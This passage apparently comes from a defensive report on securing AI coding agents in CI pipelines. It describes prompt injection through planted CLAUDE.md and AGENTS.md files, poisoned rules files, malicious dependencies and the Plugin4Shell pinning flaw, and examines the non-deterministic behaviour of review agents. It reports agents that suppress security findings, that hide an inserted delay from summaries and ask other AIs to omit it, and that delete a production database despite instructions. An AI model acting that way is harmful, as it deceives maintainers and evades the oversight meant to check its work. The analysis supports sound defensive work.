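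Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models from their makers in the study, resisted every attack in the table. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, obeyed both instruction files, so the problem may not disappear as models improve. Isbarov and colleagues decline to infer a trend from two attacks per model, and they cannot say whether capability, training or the harness's own prompt explains the resistance.

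Later attacks are further reason for caution. The AI Now Institute built its exploit against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both newer than the models that resisted here, although it hid its instructions elsewhere in a library's files. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, reports that Codex carried out an attacker's instructions from AGENTS.md before starting the user's request. He ran Codex in its non-interactive mode, where, as in a pipeline, nobody is present to answer a question.

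On GitHub, each attack either succeeded in all five runs against a given model or failed in all five. Wording did not explain this consistency, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Isbarov and colleagues had another model reword two attacks ten ways for each route, and every version delivered through an instruction file succeeded, while every version delivered through a description failed.

Five runs per route are enough to show that the route matters. If it made no difference, all five successes in ten independent runs would fall on the instruction file's side only once in 252 cases. But five runs are far too few to show that a model is safe. By the researchers' calculation, an attack that fails five times out of five could still work up to 43.4% of the time, and one that succeeds five times out of five could work as little as 56.6% of the time. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence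 would take about 300 failures in a row.

### GitLab and Hugging Face

The attack works if a checkout step puts the outsider's file where the harness will load it, so it should also work outside GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues moved two attacks on Claude Code, one targeting credentials and the other targeting the review, to GitLab and Hugging Face. Both attacks succeeded through CLAUDE.md in all five runs on all three platforms.

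Results from the description route varied more. It failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the credential theft worked five times out of five and the review manipulation worked once. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives descriptions the same authority as instruction files, but they did not examine its internals. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results do not cover GitLab's own agent product.

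### Telling a reviewer what not to report

An attacker who wants a flaw in the product can submit it and persuade the reviewer not to report it, without stealing a credential. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with a pull request that added protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another site. The new code used the ordinary equality operator to compare secret tokens. That comparison can stop at the first character that differs, so an attacker may be able to work out from the response time how much of her guess is right. A comment beside the code described the comparison as safe against this timing attack.

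The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file. Its section on review scope included an instruction not to flag comparison operators in security code, on the grounds that a separate security team checked them. Claude followed the instruction, describing the token comparison as properly handled and raising only points unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the code without the file, Claude reported the flaw, so it could recognise the problem and the instruction had suppressed the finding.

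Such a rule is hard to recognise as an attack because real projects divide reviews among teams, and a maintainer could have written it in good faith. It contains no instruction to run a command or reveal a secret.

Removing the agent's tools does not help, because the attacker only needs the agent to write an incomplete review. A rule against automatic merging limits the damage, but a maintainer who relies on the misleading review may still merge the flaw by hand. An attacker can also put misleading text in a pull request description, where a fake notice of an internal audit succeeded against GPT-4o mini and two Gemini Flash models but failed against every Claude model tested.

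### What three simulators missed

Researchers usually test agents in simulators, where a program imitates the tools and returns invented results. Isbarov and colleagues compared GitInject with three such simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They used 69 combinations of attack, model and assigned task. On real workflows, the attack had succeeded in 14 of these and failed in 55.

AgentDojo missed ten (71.4%) of the 14 attacks that succeeded live, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. InjecAgent and ToolEmu still agreed with the live result more often than AgentDojo did, in 79.7% of cases compared with 73.9%, because they predicted failure every time and most attacks failed. A test can therefore have a high rate of agreement without detecting any successful attacks.

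The simulators missed the attacks because they do not reproduce the contents of a real runner. For example, GitHub's checkout step stores the workflow token in Git's local settings so that later steps can use it. In a simulator, a model may obey the attacker and look for the token, but the simulated tool returns an empty result and the simulator records a failed attack. AgentDojo also made the opposite error in eight cases, predicting success where a real sandbox or network restriction would have stopped the attack.

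The miss rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Six of the ten underlying test tasks needed something that exists only on a live runner, and the simulators were not designed for pipelines. The rates therefore do not estimate how often simulators fail in general, and Isbarov and colleagues accept that a simulator with realistic runner contents would do better.

Live testing also showed that one of the researchers' own findings was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proposed hiding instructions in a failing test's error message so that a repair agent would move a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it first checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

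### Countermeasures and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented:

| Defence | Useful tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Remaining attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | All |
| Checkout step does not store the workflow token | 5 | 6 | Four manipulated reviews, theft of the Gemini key, model bill |
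| Restricted tools | 4 | 5 | Four manipulated reviews, model bill |
| Removal of Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 | Both attacks through the description, model bill |
| Agent runs only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 | None in this set |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | All, though automatic merging is off |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 | 2 | Manipulated review through the description, model bill |
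| The same three measures, and trusted authors only | 3 | 0 | None in this set |

The simplest measure is to add one line to the workflow, `persist-credentials: false`, which stops the checkout step from leaving the workflow token on disk. It did not block any useful work in the test, and the researchers recommend it for every repository, with or without an agent. It does not protect the Gemini key, which the attack took from a running process.

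The trusted-author filter stopped every attack in the set because all of them came from outsiders. It refuses to serve any outsider, so a team that wants outsiders' work reviewed automatically can't use it. It also doesn't protect against a harmful instruction file that a maintainer has already merged.

Removing Markdown files addresses the misplaced authority most directly, but the list of files to remove keeps changing. During the study, the ways to configure an agent expanded from Markdown files to include custom commands in TOML and custom tools in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test whether these could be used for an attack, but if they can, a filter for Markdown would miss them.

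More generally, Isbarov and colleagues propose not loading any of the agent's configuration files from an untrusted branch. A workflow could load them from the default branch instead, so the reviewer would still learn the project's real conventions. But the maintainers would need a complete list of these files, and the vendor can add to that list with any new version.

### Rules that developers copy from strangers

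Developers also adopt instruction files voluntarily, often from public collections. In the Rules File Backdoor, which the security company Pillar published in March 2025, an attacker hides instructions in a rules file for the coding editor Cursor or for GitHub Copilot. According to Isbarov and colleagues, the attack uses invisible characters, including marks that control text direction, so a person reading the file sees nothing wrong.

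*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how coding editors respond to poisoned rules. Its test program, AIShellJack, adds one of 314 malicious requests to an ordinary rules file from a popular collection. The requests cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Most only describe an action, such as creating a new user account, and leave the editor to work out the command.

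In Cursor's automatic mode, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the requests succeeded, depending on the programming project. In a comparison of editors and models on one of those projects, the success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor's automatic mode.

Liu and colleagues ran each request once and let the editors execute commands without asking permission. They counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command matching the malicious request, even if the command did not fully carry out the intended action. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of successful attacks had fully carried it out. The models date from mid-2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

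The experiment also suggests that putting an instruction in a rules file is not enough by itself to get it followed. The original requests came under a heading that called them a mandatory first step, with debugging as the stated reason. In a smaller test with 20 requests, one version with weaker framing succeeded once and another never did. Two other versions, which moved or lightly reworded the request but kept the framing, succeeded 17 and 19 times. Whether the editors complied apparently still depended on whether an instruction looked legitimate, and an attacker could make it look legitimate through wording.

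### Dependencies that write instruction files

An instruction file can also appear after the checkout, with no trace in the pull request. A dependency, a package that the project needs, can create one because it can run code while the project builds or runs. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, used a dependency this way to redirect Codex.

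The team wrote a malicious library and added it to a small program that printed a greeting. The library checked for an environment variable that exists only where Codex runs, so it behaved normally on a developer's own machine. When it detected Codex, it wrote an AGENTS.md file. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention the delay in its summaries or commit messages.

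A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex found the new file, followed its instructions and inserted the delay. In a code comment, it also asked any AI system summarising the change not to mention the delay. A second model followed this request and left the delay out of its summary of the resulting pull request.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what risk it added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the delay in the changed lines. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair because the attacker must already be able to run code in the project's build.

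OpenAI's argument is strong for the library in this test, which was part of the finished program and so could have caused the delay itself. The argument is weaker for a dependency that a project uses only for tests, because such a package normally doesn't reach users. Instructions in it could lead the agent to change the product's own source code, and that change would remain after the maintainers removed the package. NVIDIA had also switched off the agent's internet access, but this does not prevent the attack, because the harmful change leaves the isolated environment through the pull request that the developer asked for.

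AGENTS.md is hard to protect at the right moment. Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, notes that the Codex sandbox makes two of its configuration folders read-only but leaves AGENTS.md in the project's main folder unprotected. A user can add a rule that stops the agent from changing the file, but the rule does not stop a dependency from writing it before Codex starts.

Criminals have begun to use agents' settings in a similar way. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that malware of the Shai-Hulud family adds commands to Claude Code's settings that run whenever a session starts. Uninstalling the infected package may leave those commands in place. The harness runs them directly, so the model cannot refuse.

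### Plugins and Plugin4Shell

Plugins are another source of instructions. A plugin may contain scripts, connections to other services and "skills", written guidance for particular tasks. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* points out that a skill can teach an agent how to manage a project's dependencies. The plugin's author can then influence what other code the agent installs.

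According to Red Hat (2026), every component of a Claude Code plugin has all the permissions of the user who installed the plugin. A skill may run a command that calls a script that contacts an outside service, even though the user agreed only to the installation. In the setup Red Hat examined, anyone who reinstalled a plugin received whatever code was then on its default branch.

The standard protection against unexpected changes is to pin a plugin to one reviewed version. Git identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from its contents. A marketplace reviews one commit and records its hash, and the agent should install that commit. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this process that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the pinned commit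 but never checked that they had received it.

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains how an attacker who controls a plugin's repository can substitute their own code for the reviewed commit. The attacker creates a branch with the pinned hash as its name and makes it the default branch. When Claude Code, Codex or Copilot requests the hash, Git can select the branch instead of the commit. The agent then installs the attacker's code and reports success. Gemini CLI fetched commits differently, but an attacker could exploit a similar ambiguity there.

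AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. A user who had installed a harmless plugin could receive a malicious replacement without doing anything. The marketplace first had to move its pin to a new commit, according to AIR's explanation in Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). A pipeline job that installs plugins on a fresh runner would repeat the faulty checkout on every run, even without background updates.

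Vendors received AIR's report in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. GitHub replied that its site forbids branch names that imitate hashes, but the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, as IlSoftware.it reports. Google retired Gemini CLI without a fix and directed users to a newer tool, Antigravity.

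AIR built working attacks against all four agents but reports no real attacker using the flaw. In two other studies, AIR's own test plugin reached more than 26,000 agents, and AIR found 925 hijacked skills in use by 134,000 agents. Those figures support the claim that attackers can gain control of a popular plugin, but they are not counts of Plugin4Shell victims. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter for such add-ons.

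An agent can reliably guard against the flaw by comparing the commit it received with the one it requested and stopping if they differ. No equally exact check exists for the guidance inside a plugin. A reviewer can confirm that the agent will load the approved text but still misjudge what the agent will do after reading it.

### Pinning, signing and central control

Several proposals would treat agent configuration like a project's other software dependencies. The simplest extends pinning to individual files. A developer who writes as samy proposes Seal, a list of hashes for every file in a plugin, stored in the project's repository. The agent recalculates the hashes before loading the plugin and flags or blocks any difference. The method needs no secret keys and would detect when a dependency had altered a listed file.

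When a pull request is checked, the list of hashes has to come from the default branch. An outsider who changes a file can also update its hash in her branch, so the two will match if the check uses her copy of the list. The workflow that runs the check also has to come from the default branch, because under the `pull_request` trigger she could delete the check.

Pinning also covers only the files that somebody thought to include. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has hashed each user-defined hook (a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment) and skipped any new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Datadog Security Labs notes that the hash covers the hook's definition but not the scripts it calls, so an attacker could change a script without touching the approved hook that calls it. A pinned instruction file that tells an agent to follow another document would have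 the same weakness.

A digital signature goes further than a hash by showing that someone with a particular private key approved the file. If a harness accepted only files signed by the maintainers, it would reject the outsider's CLAUDE.md in GitInject without the model having to judge the text. It would reject the AGENTS.md file from NVIDIA's test in the same way, provided that it checked the file after the dependency had run.

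*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes a wider system along these lines. The system stores approved agent definitions in a registry, checks their hashes at installation and records changes in a log that exposes tampering. It also enforces limits on commands with ordinary code rather than relying on a model. The seal on its lists of approved files uses a shared secret key, and anyone who holds the key can produce a valid seal, so Madatha presents the seal as protection against accidental or automated corruption. In his tests, the checks caught deliberately introduced violations, but he has not tested the system with developers or against an attacker trying to get around it.

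Companies can also make this decision centrally rather than in each repository. Cyber Security News reports that administrators can push a Claude Code plugin to a whole organisation through centrally managed settings. This gives the company one place to approve or withdraw instructions, but an attacker who gains access to it can reach every team at once. Central control also suits open-source projects less well, because their contributors do not share an employer.

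All of these methods depend on someone reading the configuration before approving it, but Madatha's survey of 10,008 public repositories suggests that many files receive little attention. Some 58% of the agent configuration files he tracked had only one recorded version, though he treats this figure as merely indicative because newer files have had less time to change. About 10.1% were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, and 75.5% of the matching pairs crossed organisational boundaries, so many maintainers would be signing text that somebody else wrote. If they had copied a poisoned rules file with invisible characters, their signature would cover them too, and the harness would load the hidden instructions as approved.

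## Non-deterministic behaviour and what a security gate can promise

A conventional security gate gives the same verdict whenever it checks the same change against the same rules. An agent is non-deterministic, so it can behave differently from run to run with the same input and settings. If a team uses a review agent as its gate, the agent may block a flaw on one run and pass it on the next, even if the code, prompt and model haven't changed.

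### Behaviour that changes for other reasons

An agent's verdict may also change because the input has changed slightly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "consistency", how similarly an agent behaves when nothing changes, from "robustness", how well it handles changes such as a reworded request. A perfectly consistent reviewer could still reverse its verdict when a contributor rewrites a comment.

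A provider can also update the model. Ortin (2026) warns in *SafeLLM4SE* that a service's behaviour may change even while the model's identifier and settings stay the same. So if a team sees two different verdicts a month apart, it can't tell from them alone whether the model changed or the runs varied. Several runs on the same day would help to show how much the verdict varies without an update.

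An agent that exceeds its task poses a different problem, which can arise without an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues cite press reports that the AI assistant of Replit, which makes an online coding tool, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Making the assistant more consistent would not have been a remedy, because the deletion would have been just as harmful if it had happened on every run. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes from a database incident that the possible damage depends on what the agent is able to do, and that a warning in its prompt removes none of those abilities.

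### How identical runs come apart

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. A language model writes its output in tokens (unrelated to access tokens), each usually a word or part of a word. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random using these probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely one, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

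In practice it does, because the probabilities themselves can change slightly between runs. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each sum rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

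A model's calculation contains a vast number of such additions, and a shared server does not always perform them in the same order. The server groups requests from different customers into batches for efficiency, and the size of a batch can affect how the hardware divides up the work. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. This rarely matters when one piece of text is far more likely than the rest. But when the top two are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and therefore which one the model selects at temperature 0.

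Tools also add variation. A test may time out on a slow runner but finish on a fast one, or a network request may fail once and then succeed. When a tool's result differs between runs, the model continues from a different input.

An agent's loop can turn a small difference into a large one, because everything the model writes becomes part of the context for its next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs in which the same model, at temperature 0, tried to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 pieces of text were identical. The model then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched one file and eventually put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved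 the task.

Such early splits were typical. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, half of the compared pairs of runs at its usual temperature had diverged by the fifth piece of text. At temperature 0, half had diverged by the 56th piece, which is still very early in a run that may involve dozens of tool calls.

### What sixty thousand runs showed

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a real GitHub issue and automated tests check the result. They ran all twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

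Over ten passes through the benchmark, the gap between an agent's best and worst share of tasks solved ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One pairing of model and harness, run at temperature 0, solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst pass and 25.2% in its best. Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation for any pairing, and it made one model, DeepSWE-preview, much worse. With one harness, that model solved 31.4% of tasks on average at its usual temperature, but 20.4% at temperature 0.

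These totals understate how unreliable an agent can be on a single task, because a success on one task can cancel out a failure on another. Two further measures show this. The first, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, while pass^k estimates the chance that all k succeed. If an agent attempts each task m times and succeeds c times, the formulas are:

pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

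pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent solves a task in eight of ten runs. Only two runs failed, so any five runs must include a success, and pass@5 is 100%. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five runs, only C(8, 5) = 56 consist entirely of successes, so pass^5 is about 22%.

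With one harness, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%, a gap of 37.4 points. (The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst cases, but its results section uses that figure for the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.) Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a narrower gap of 27.1 points, from 76.2% to 49.1%.

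The right measure depends on the agent's job. A developer who can try a repair agent five times and keep a patch that works cares about pass@5. A security gate has to work every time, so pass^k is the relevant measure.

### Newer models

All three models in that study were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and they were weaker than the best commercial models of late 2026. Less direct evidence suggests that newer models still have the problem.

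*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models five times each on 100 new programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 67.3% and 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. That figure reflects difficulty as well as inconsistency, since a model that fails a task in all five runs is consistent. The researchers, who work for the freelancing company Toptal, also chose the tasks because current models found them hard.

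*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates the two effects better. Of the 24 tasks that an agent completed at least once in five runs, only 12 were completed all five times. The share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for a GPT model to 46% for Claude Sonnet. Even this share was unstable, as the same Sonnet configuration gave 25.3% in separate runs on a larger set of tasks. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%.

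Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. This is evidence against the assumption that a more capable model will automatically be more consistent, although the paper dates from February 2026 and does not cover the newest models.

### Scanning the same code again

Programming benchmarks measure whether an agent can complete a task, but a security gate depends on whether the agent notices a flaw. Several teams have tested this by repeating the same scan.

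*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious places in code, then asks a model to judge each one. The researchers scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times, with the small model GPT-5 mini judging the same 8,115 places each time. The number of findings was fairly steady, between 125 and 147 per scan, but the places reported varied. Together the scans reported 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in all ten scans and 55 in only one.

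Almost all of this variation came from the model changing its verdict from "buggy" to "false positive", rather than from failed or incomplete jobs. The model gave 93.1% of the places the same verdict every time, but the unstable cases were concentrated among those it had some reason to flag, which are the ones that matter to a gate. The study covers one library, and nobody confirmed that the findings were real vulnerabilities.

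Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between stable and unstable findings in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the results with those of Snyk's conventional scanner. When a configuration reported a flaw that the scanner also reported, it usually did so in every run (134 of 158 cases). Of the 161 findings that the scanner did not report, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs. Snyk sells the scanner and used its output as the reference, so a finding that the scanner did not report is not necessarily a mistake.

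Known vulnerabilities provide a more independent standard. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one published flaw, and repeated every combination of model, plugin and prompt three times. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw most often, in 63% of its runs, and gave the same result in all three repetitions in 75% of cases. Gemini 3.1 was consistent in 95% of cases, partly because it missed the same flaws every time, and found the flaw in only 48% of runs. In one plugin, no model found the flaw in any of 90 attempts.

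### Ten submissions of the same flaw

Suppose a review agent catches a flaw in 90% of independent runs. An attacker submits the flaw ten times, for instance by pushing small updates to her pull request to rerun the workflow. The chance that the agent catches it every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the flaw has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

Resubmitting the same change to a conventional gate gains an attacker nothing, but each submission to this agent gives her another chance, and by the seventh she is more likely than not to have succeeded. A 99% catch rate would reduce the chance of at least one miss in ten submissions to about 10%, but that chance would still pass 50% after 69 submissions. These figures don't account for what the attacker can learn from each refusal.

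Independence is a strong assumption, however, and a reported catch rate of 90% is usually an average over many flaws. The agent may catch each flaw 90% of the time, as in the example, or it may always catch nine flaws out of ten and always miss the tenth. In the second case, a randomly chosen flaw has a 10% chance of getting through, whether the attacker submits it once or a hundred times. The risk over ten submissions can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 65% for the same average. If the agent always caught 80% of flaws and caught each of the others half the time, for example, the risk would be about 20%.

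Real agents seem to fall between the extremes. In the Pillow scans, most verdicts never changed, and the rest varied from scan to scan. GitInject's repeated attacks were nearly identical from run to run, which is closer to the second extreme.

The 10% figure can understate the risk, because attackers do not choose flaws at random. An attacker who finds a flaw that the agent always misses can use it every time. An average does not show whether such flaws exist, so a team needs to run the agent repeatedly on each flaw in its test set and examine the results for each flaw separately.

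Mistakes can also be correlated within a single run. The Pillow scanner had the model judge places in the code in small batches, and the doubtful verdicts in a batch tended to change together. If a review agent behaves the same way, it may miss both of two flaws in one pull request more often than their separate catch rates suggest.

### What repeated votes gain and cost

A team can run the reviewer several times on each submission and combine the verdicts. The table shows the effect of three runs if they are independent and each has a 90% chance of catching the flaw and an illustrative 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless change.

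| Rule for blocking a change | Flaw passes one submission | Flaw passes at least once in ten | Harmless change blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only run flags it | 10% | 65% | 5% |
| At least two of three runs flag it | 2.8% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Any of three runs flags it | 0.1% | 1% | 14% |

Blocking a change when any run flags it gives the strongest protection, but it also stops about one harmless change in seven. A majority vote produces fewer missed attacks and fewer false alarms than a single run, though an attacker with ten attempts still has about a one in four chance of getting through at least once. Both rules triple the cost of running the model.

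The gains shrink as the runs become more alike. If the agent always misses the same one flaw in ten, all three runs miss it, and neither rule lowers the 10% risk. Different models may miss different flaws, which is a reason to use several models as reviewers rather than run one repeatedly. But no model in the test by Neef and colleagues found the flaw in the last plugin, so different models can still miss the same flaw.

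A majority vote can also hide how uncertain a model is. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) tested models three times on the same code. On average, the share of cases in which at least two runs agreed was 24 percentage points higher than the share in which all three agreed on one dataset, and 36 points higher on the other. A gate that records only the majority verdict would not distinguish split votes from unanimous ones. Sending split votes to a person would keep that information but give reviewers more work.

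In the Pillow study, scanning repeatedly with a small, cheap model was better value than scanning once with an expensive one. Each scan with the small model cost about $161. A second scan added 32 findings on average, a third added 18, and later scans added fewer. One scan with the much larger GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and produced a similar number of findings, and ten scans with the small model covered nearly all of them.

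Somebody then has to check the longer list. When the researchers used the same scanner on 14 other projects, a later stage tried to trigger the reported bugs in running software. It assessed 2,125 findings and rejected 1,099 of them as harmless or not exploitable.

Repeating a scan also cannot find flaws that the scanner's fixed rules never pass to the model. Maintainers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in the scanned version of Pillow, and the rules had passed only five of them to the model. A typical scan reported one of those five, and the ten scans together reported four.

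### Fixed versions and deterministic inference

Many providers let customers request a fixed, or "pinned", version of a model. Pinning should prevent an announced update from changing a gate's behaviour, but two runs of a pinned model can still differ because of sampling or rounding.

It is also unclear how fixed pinned model versions are. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, quote OpenAI's assurance that a pinned model will not change in ways that affect its outputs, and note that nobody has shown how far this holds. They tried to repeat 18 published studies that used OpenAI's models, but only five were complete enough to run, and none of the five could be fully reproduced. Changes to a pinned model could explain the differences in results, but so could missing details and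 ordinary variation.

A team can check for changes in an agent's behaviour itself by regularly running the agent on a private set of flawed and harmless code changes, but this takes many runs. Ortin recommends repeating a test until the confidence interval, the range of rates compatible with the results, is narrow enough for the decision. For a reviewer that catches about 90% of flaws, narrowing the 95% interval to ten points takes about 140 runs. A smaller test could easily miss a drop from 90% to 88%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between coding agents requires running each one through the full benchmark about nine times.

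Deterministic inference goes further and is meant to make the model's calculation itself repeatable. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) mentions two such systems, LLM-42 and CoRun, which address variation from batching and from the low-level routines that run on the hardware. A team that runs its own model can choose such software, but a team that uses a hosted model depends on its provider to offer it. In either case, tools can still return different results from one run to the next.

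When deterministic inference works, an attacker who resubmits exactly the same change to the same agent gets the same verdict, so retrying doesn't help her. Developers can also reproduce a failure in order to fix it, and replaying a run would help investigators. But the attacker controls the text of her pull request. She can add a space or reword a comment, and the model then performs a different calculation. Bjarnason and colleagues cite research in which changes to spacing, punctuation or letter case substantially shifted models' performance. Small edits can therefore give her the chance of a different verdict that randomness used to provide.

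### When an agent is repeatably wrong

Even perfect repeatability would not make a gate secure, because an input that fools the agent once would fool it every time. The experiments contain many errors that recurred across runs. One of the JavaScript projects in the Snyk study had a function that looked like a vulnerable database query but only wrote the query to a log and returned an empty list. Claude reported a database vulnerability there in all 25 runs. In the largest project, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting gave perfectly stable results, but its agreement score with Snyk's scanner was 40%, and it missed the same file-access flaws in every run.

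Consistency is a poor sign of correctness on hard tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that consistent agents were generally right more often, but that the reverse was true for three of four models on the hardest questions. Models behaved consistently on a hard question in 61 cases and were wrong in 52 of them.

Determinism and security are different properties, but repeatability still has some value for security. Testing a repeatable agent helps predict its next run on the same input, whereas a single successful test of an agent whose behaviour varies is weak evidence of what it will do next time. Neither kind of agent offers a guarantee about untested inputs, and an attacker can choose from an unlimited number of those.

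### Fixed checks around a varying agent

A gate can still give firm guarantees if ordinary code, rather than the agent, makes the final decision. Mandl and colleagues propose letting an agent vary freely inside a bounded part of the process, which they call a deterministic envelope. Before the agent starts, the team records the starting code, the prompt, the model version, the agent's tools and permissions, and the conditions the result must meet. The result remains a proposal until a fixed exit check has tested it against those conditions.

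For a repair agent, the gate might require that a patch change only files in one folder, add no dependencies and pass the project's tests. Two runs may produce quite different patches, and the gate may accept both under the same conditions. If the gate rejects every patch that touches the release workflow file, and the agent cannot alter the gate, even an attacker with complete control of the agent cannot use it to change that workflow.

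An exit check comes too late for actions with immediate effects, such as sending data or deleting a database, so the harness has to control those before they happen. Mandl and colleagues cite an experiment by Dhage in which restricting an agent's choice of tools and checking its output had mixed effects on repeatability. Most configurations became fully reproducible only when a program also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool call. Mandl and colleagues illustrate their own design with examples from regulated software development but do not test it against an attacker.

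The checks also need to examine the work itself rather than the agent's account of it. In the 1,750 runs Jarmak describes, one model submitted work in every one of its trials, but an independent test accepted only 44% of it. The Pillow scanner's developers built a stricter test for security patches. A program runs a working attack, which must fail against the patched software and succeed again when the patch is removed. This rules out a patch that appears to work only because the attack stopped working for some other reason, but it does not show that the patch blocks other ways of exploiting the same flaw.

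A pipeline with a fixed check can still produce different results each time, because the agent may submit different code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models by having them write and repair small Python programs, then judging the results with two conventional scanners. Each setup was repeated ten times. On average, about 81% of the runs for a given task ended in that task's most common verdict. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced at least one kind of finding that the scanners had not reported before, so a gate needs to scan the whole repaired program, not just check that the original flaw is gone.

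Each check also covers only the property it was built to test. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of checker on 8,918 C++ programs, most of them written by three open-weight models. In the subset where sanitizers could be used, these tools, which watch for memory and arithmetic errors while a program runs, flagged 657 programs. A bounded model checker, which searches mathematically for inputs that would cause an error, flagged 1,280 programs in the same subset. Both flagged only 120 of the same programs. The programs were solutions to programming contest problems, so the overlap may differ for ordinary software, but passing one checker was weak evidence of passing the other.

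Conventional scanners can also make the same mistake on every run. In all 25 runs on the largest JavaScript project in the Snyk study, Claude reported a database vulnerability that Snyk's own scanner had never reported, and the researchers think it is probably real. This supports using both, but if the agent can overrule a fixed check, a bad change may get through when the agent happens to miss the flaw or falls for a prompt injection. An agent that can only add objections may still delay a harmless change or miss a flaw that the fixed checks also miss, but it can't let through a change that those checks would have stopped.

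## Reconstructing what an agent did and why

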